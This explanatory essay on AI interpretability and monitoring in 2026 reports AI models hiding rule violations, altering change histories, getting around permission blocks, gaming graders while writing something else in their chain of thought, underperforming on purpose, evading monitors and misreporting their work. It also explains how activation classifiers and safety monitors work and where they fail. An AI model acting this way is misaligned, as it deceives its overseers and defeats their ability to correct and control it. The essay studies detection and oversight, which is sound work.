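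We can't tell from past results which forecast is right. A field can fail for ten years and then succeed, and Anthropic went from finding features in a toy model to tracing individual answers in a commercial one in under two years. But larger versions of the same methods may not solve the problems Nanda describes.

Anthropic's 2027 goal will be easier to check than the longer forecasts if the company says what "most model problems" means. A method that found 80% of hidden goals would meet the ordinary meaning of "most". If it never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model has a hidden goal from 10% to about 2%. That would be a large improvement, but perhaps not enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

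### Competing with other methods, or adding to them

Some of the dispute comes from different ideas of what "useful" means. The 2026 edition addresses whether interpretability is competitive with other evaluation methods. Nanda wants it as one layer of defence, and a method can be useful in that role without being competitive.

Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text catches 80 out of 100 attempts at deception. One internal method also catches 80, but they are the same 80, so it adds nothing. A second internal method catches only 30, but 10 of those are among the 20 that the text monitor missed, so adding it to the text monitor raises the total to 90. A company should choose the second method, unless it raises too many false alarms, even though the first catches far more on its own. Researchers need to report how far the errors of different methods overlap, because separate accuracy scores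 do not show this.

The Singapore Consensus does not settle which standard to use. Bengio and colleagues describe the original 2025 version as the work of AI scientists from several countries who set out research priorities in risk assessment, development and control. People can agree that a topic deserves research without agreeing that the research will succeed. The 2026 version supports monitoring tools, including those that read only text, so it fits Nanda's idea of layers better than Amodei's idea of a brain scan.

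McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, would ask who needs an explanation and for what purpose. He and colleagues at York argued in 2021 that developers should link explanations of an AI system to explanations of the decisions people made while developing it. An engineer looking for a fault might be satisfied with a list of features. A regulator would also want to know why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable, which can't be learned from the model's features.

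Interpretability might also help persuade people that a danger is real. Amodei thinks it is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that an AI system is dangerous. In the discussion of Nanda's post, another safety researcher doubted that anything but behavioural evidence would convince outsiders. Anthropic combined interpretability with behavioural evidence when it suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers intervened in the model's activations, and the evidence they could show outsiders was that the model then behaved worse.

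## Use of interpretability in 2026 model releases

The February 2026 report's finding that developers made little use of interpretability is now partly out of date. Bengio and colleagues assessed evidence published before December 2025, and no later edition or Key Update seems to have come out by late November 2026. Since that cutoff, Anthropic has searched the internals of its Claude Mythos Preview model on a large scale, and OpenAI has begun running classifiers on its models' activations throughout much of their training. This adoption doesn't show whether the methods are competitive with other evaluations, because a company can adopt a method without measuring how much it adds. Most of the published results also come from the companies that built the models.

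### Searching the training of Claude Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "white-box" analyses of the model's internals. In one, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an algorithm reinforces a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks.

Anthropic again used a sparse autoencoder, this time on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's guide to the system card. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers used gradients to estimate which features affected the output.

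hugobowne describes the monitoring itself in *Section 4b*. An automated system worked in three steps:

1. It regularly took samples of what the model wrote and did during training.
2. It flagged samples in which a feature for something like deception, cheating or evaluation awareness was in the top 1% of its activations.
3. It grouped similar samples and kept those that showed worrying behaviour.

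The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly examined staged scenarios. This search covered ordinary training, so it could find problems that no tester had thought to stage. But a top-1% threshold flags about 1% of samples however well or badly the model behaves, so the number of flags can't show how common a problem is. If the model cheated in 5% of samples, one feature could flag at most a fifth of them. (This assumes that Anthropic calculated the percentile over the same samples.)

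### Concealment, and whether the text gave it away

The newsletter kenhuangus reports that in less than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. It describes three cases. In one, the model got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and then disguised how accurate its answer was. In another, it exploited a flaw to edit files it had no permission to change, and altered the change history so the edits would not appear there. In the third, it tried to get around a block on its permissions by obscuring what it was doing.

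Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. The behaviour already suggested concealment, so the internal evidence confirmed a suspicion rather than revealing a new problem. Confirmation can still be useful because an altered record might be an accident. As an invented example, suppose investigators think there is a 70% chance that the change was deliberate, and that the concealment feature activates in 80% of deliberate cases and 20% of accidental ones. If the feature is active, the probability rises to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. Measuring the real figures would require many cases in which investigators already knew whether the model had meant to hide something.

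The more important claim, from Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, is that the model's activations showed it reasoning about how to game the graders that scored its work, while it wrote something completely different in its chain of thought. Vellum, a software company, writes that Anthropic could detect this only by reading the model's internal representations. If this is right, it is direct evidence that internal methods can catch what a monitor reading the chain of thought would miss. It would not show how often they do so, or how often they would wrongly flag a model that was only thinking about what a good answer looks like.

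Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic also looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so, and suppressed the representations linked to that recognition to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to hugobowne's *Overview* of the card. The model did better than its predecessors on nearly every measure of safety and alignment, but Anthropic argued that its rare misaligned actions could do more damage because it was more capable. The interpretability findings support this judgement, since a capable model that hides its violations is more dangerous than one that makes careless mistakes. But they did not determine the release decision, because the model's ability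 to carry out cyberattacks was already a reason to restrict it.

Anthropic used the same kind of analysis in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that this analysis is now a routine part of the company's releases.

### Explanations written by the model

Researchers or AI models have to label a sparse autoencoder's features, and the labels can be wrong. In *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic describes a method that skips this step by training Claude to explain its own activations in words.

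Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder aims to reconstruct a model's activations, but from text instead of a list of features. Researchers can use the accuracy of the reconstruction to score an explanation without knowing the correct one. The lack of known correct explanations has been a problem in the field since saliency maps.

Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Anthropic also reports that the explanations helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

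The Opus 4.6 case is more convincing, although it has less to do with safety. Researchers can check a claim about training data by looking at the data, and could test it further by training without that data. They have no similar record for checking a claim about what Mythos Preview was "thinking".

A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that every word of the explanation is true. Suppose the activations contain only two pieces of information, that the model is cheating and that a grader will read its answer. An explanation with only those two facts could get the same score as one in which the model is cheating and is afraid the grader will catch it, because both contain everything needed to rebuild the activations. An auditor who read the second explanation might report a motive that the model never had.

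Anthropic has released the method's code and a website, built with Neuronpedia, for trying it on several open models. Outsiders can therefore test whether the explanations are reliable in general, for instance by planting a known goal in an open model and counting how often it appears in the explanations. But they can't check what Anthropic reports about Mythos Preview, because its weights are private.

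### Gurnee and colleagues' workspace

The most ambitious interpretability claim of 2026 is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. The paper borrows global workspace theory from neuroscience. People cannot access most of what their brains do, such as adjusting posture or turning shapes into letters, but a small part is available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. According to the theory, information becomes available when it enters a shared space that many of the brain's processes can use.

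Gurnee and colleagues report something similar in the middle layers of a large language model. They call it the J-space, and the model can put its contents into words.

*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary posted on social media, describes three main findings. First, many tasks can use the same content. Once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Second, these patterns affect Claude's performance on such tasks, even though they are smaller than other patterns in the activations. Third, when the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still talked normally but lost what the summary calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

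The small size of these patterns may help explain why researchers could overlook them. Suppose the J-space contributes a pattern of length 1 to the activations, and everything else contributes a pattern of length 10 at right angles to it. The total squared length is 1 + 100 = 101. An autoencoder that reconstructed everything except the J-space would have a squared error of 1, so it would still account for 99% of the squared length. A method can therefore get a high reconstruction score while missing patterns that the model reasons with.

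The size of the deleted part also matters for the removal experiment. Deleting a large part of a model's activations could make it reason badly just by damaging it. If deleting a small part removes particular abilities but leaves fluent speech intact, damage is a less likely explanation. The best comparison would be to delete other patterns of the same size.

The J-space appeals to auditors because it would give them much less to search. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested, decides to behave well for that reason and doesn't mention this in its chain of thought. If that decision depends on deliberate reasoning, and deliberate reasoning depends on the J-space, the recognition should appear there in a form that can be put into words. An auditor could then look for it without first sorting through millions of features.

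This argument depends on both "ifs". Most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space, so harmful behaviour could bypass it too. The model with the hidden objective, for instance, recommended chocolate for soup mostly out of learned habit. A coding model could similarly have a habit of writing insecure code in certain situations without involving the J-space. An auditor who searched the J-space might then find nothing, and would be wrong to conclude that the model was safe.

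A concept in the workspace does not show what the model intends, and neither does a deception feature. "Verbalizable" means only that a model can express something, so the model's statements about its workspace could still be false. To use the J-space in a safety case, a developer would need to know how often searching it finds hidden goals in models known to have them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the finding to the thoughts that people are conscious of. Anthropic also invited commentary from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the company's report changed partly in response. This is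 useful scrutiny, similar to peer review, but they did not repeat Anthropic's experiments. An auditor doesn't need to settle whether Claude is conscious, because the J-space would be just as useful for finding hidden plans if Claude is not.

### OpenAI's monitors at every token

OpenAI's use of its models' internals is less ambitious but covers far more of what the models do. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI described how it had expanded its monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

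The first stage consists of activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect something worrying, they pass it to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

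For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It has extended the requirement to all use of the more capable GPT-6 Astra with tools. The system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Most of that presumably goes to the investigators, because reading activations takes little computing power. If an investigation takes four times as much computing power as the activity it examines, 20% would be enough to investigate 5% of all activity.

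Running a classifier at every token creates a problem of its own. Suppose its false-alarm rate is one in a million tokens. Over a task of 100,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

if errors at different tokens are independent. With a rate of one in 100,000, the chance would be about 63%, and the investigators would have to examine most tasks. The classifiers therefore need a very low error rate per token, or a way to combine tokens, as Google's probes for detecting misuse do.

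A high threshold also has a drawback. If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, they can't catch violations the classifiers miss. If the classifiers catch 90% of violations and the investigators recognise 95% of those, the system catches about 86%. Better investigators could raise this to 90% at most.

OpenAI's post gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, though the company promised more details later. It also omits the number of problems the classifiers found that a text-only monitor would have missed. That number would show whether monitoring the model's internals adds anything to monitoring its text.

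This is the clearest sign that reading a leading model's internals has become a normal part of developing it. It is a weaker reason to revise the report's conclusion about interpretability, because Bengio and colleagues assessed activation monitors separately and already considered them efficient.

### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has another reason to look beyond the text its models write. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being caught.

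OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, but the overview does not commit OpenAI to it.

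The loss of monitorability also makes some of the good news in the overview harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Two very different situations could produce this result, as these invented figures show:

| | Serious incidents | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
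| Sol | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Astra, if it behaves better | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Astra, if it is only harder to monitor | 100 | 40% | 40 |

In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra was also less likely to break security and safety restrictions, which supports the first explanation. But a developer can't rule out the second from the number of flags alone. The improvement would be more likely to be real if a monitor that used activations, and made different mistakes from the text monitor, also found half as many incidents.

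### Safety cases and a cancelled release

OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Astra was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

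This doesn't show that evidence from the model's internals was useless, and OpenAI may have used some of it to investigate the problems. But it fits a pattern in which behavioural tests can find a reason not to release a model, as long as the model misbehaves during them. The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when those tests find nothing.

On 29 September, OpenAI set out what it wants from safety cases for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes proposals on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The measures include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, keeping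 records that an agent cannot alter, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm.

The newspaper mentions no requirement for evidence from a model's internals, though OpenAI's full text may go further. Such evidence could still help with some of the proposals. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. If developers count only the cases in which a model says it is being tested, a model that recognises tests without saying so will pass. Suppose a model recognises 40% of tests but says so in only a quarter of those cases. The developer would measure 10%, so a limit of 20% would not stop the model.

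Another proposal is to hide a model's chain of thought from automated graders, because a model that loses points for what it writes there can learn to write something else. Training a model on alarms from activation classifiers carries the same risk.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, closed environments without live internet access, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Its argument at this stage therefore depends mostly on the premise that safeguards would stop a misbehaving model. Activation classifiers can help support that premise even if nobody can use them to show that the model has no harmful goals.

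### Outside assessors with limited access

Goodfire, an interpretability firm, will probably be the first outside team to analyse the internals of OpenAI's unreleased models from inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will use their own tools to analyse models during training and will report mainly to OpenAI's staff. The researchers will also publish some of their findings.

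Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Goodfire's findings may still be right, but a government would want to know what the firm was free to investigate and publish before treating them as an independent check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the published details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four.

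Apollo's assessment is closer to a test of a safety case. Its team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Astra's reduced monitorability puts the last claim in doubt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

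METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. METR has also taken part in a stress test of those monitors, and a broader test is under discussion. Such a test could provide the error rates missing from OpenAI's account of its activation classifiers. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

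Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time.

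Access is a bigger constraint for analysing internals than for reading transcripts. A model with 100 layers and 5,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces a megabyte of activations for every token, while the token itself takes up a few bytes. A million tokens would produce a terabyte. Assessors can't easily take that much data away, so they depend on the developer's computers and on its permission to run their own analyses there. Transcripts can also contain too much text for people to analyse unaided. When researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.
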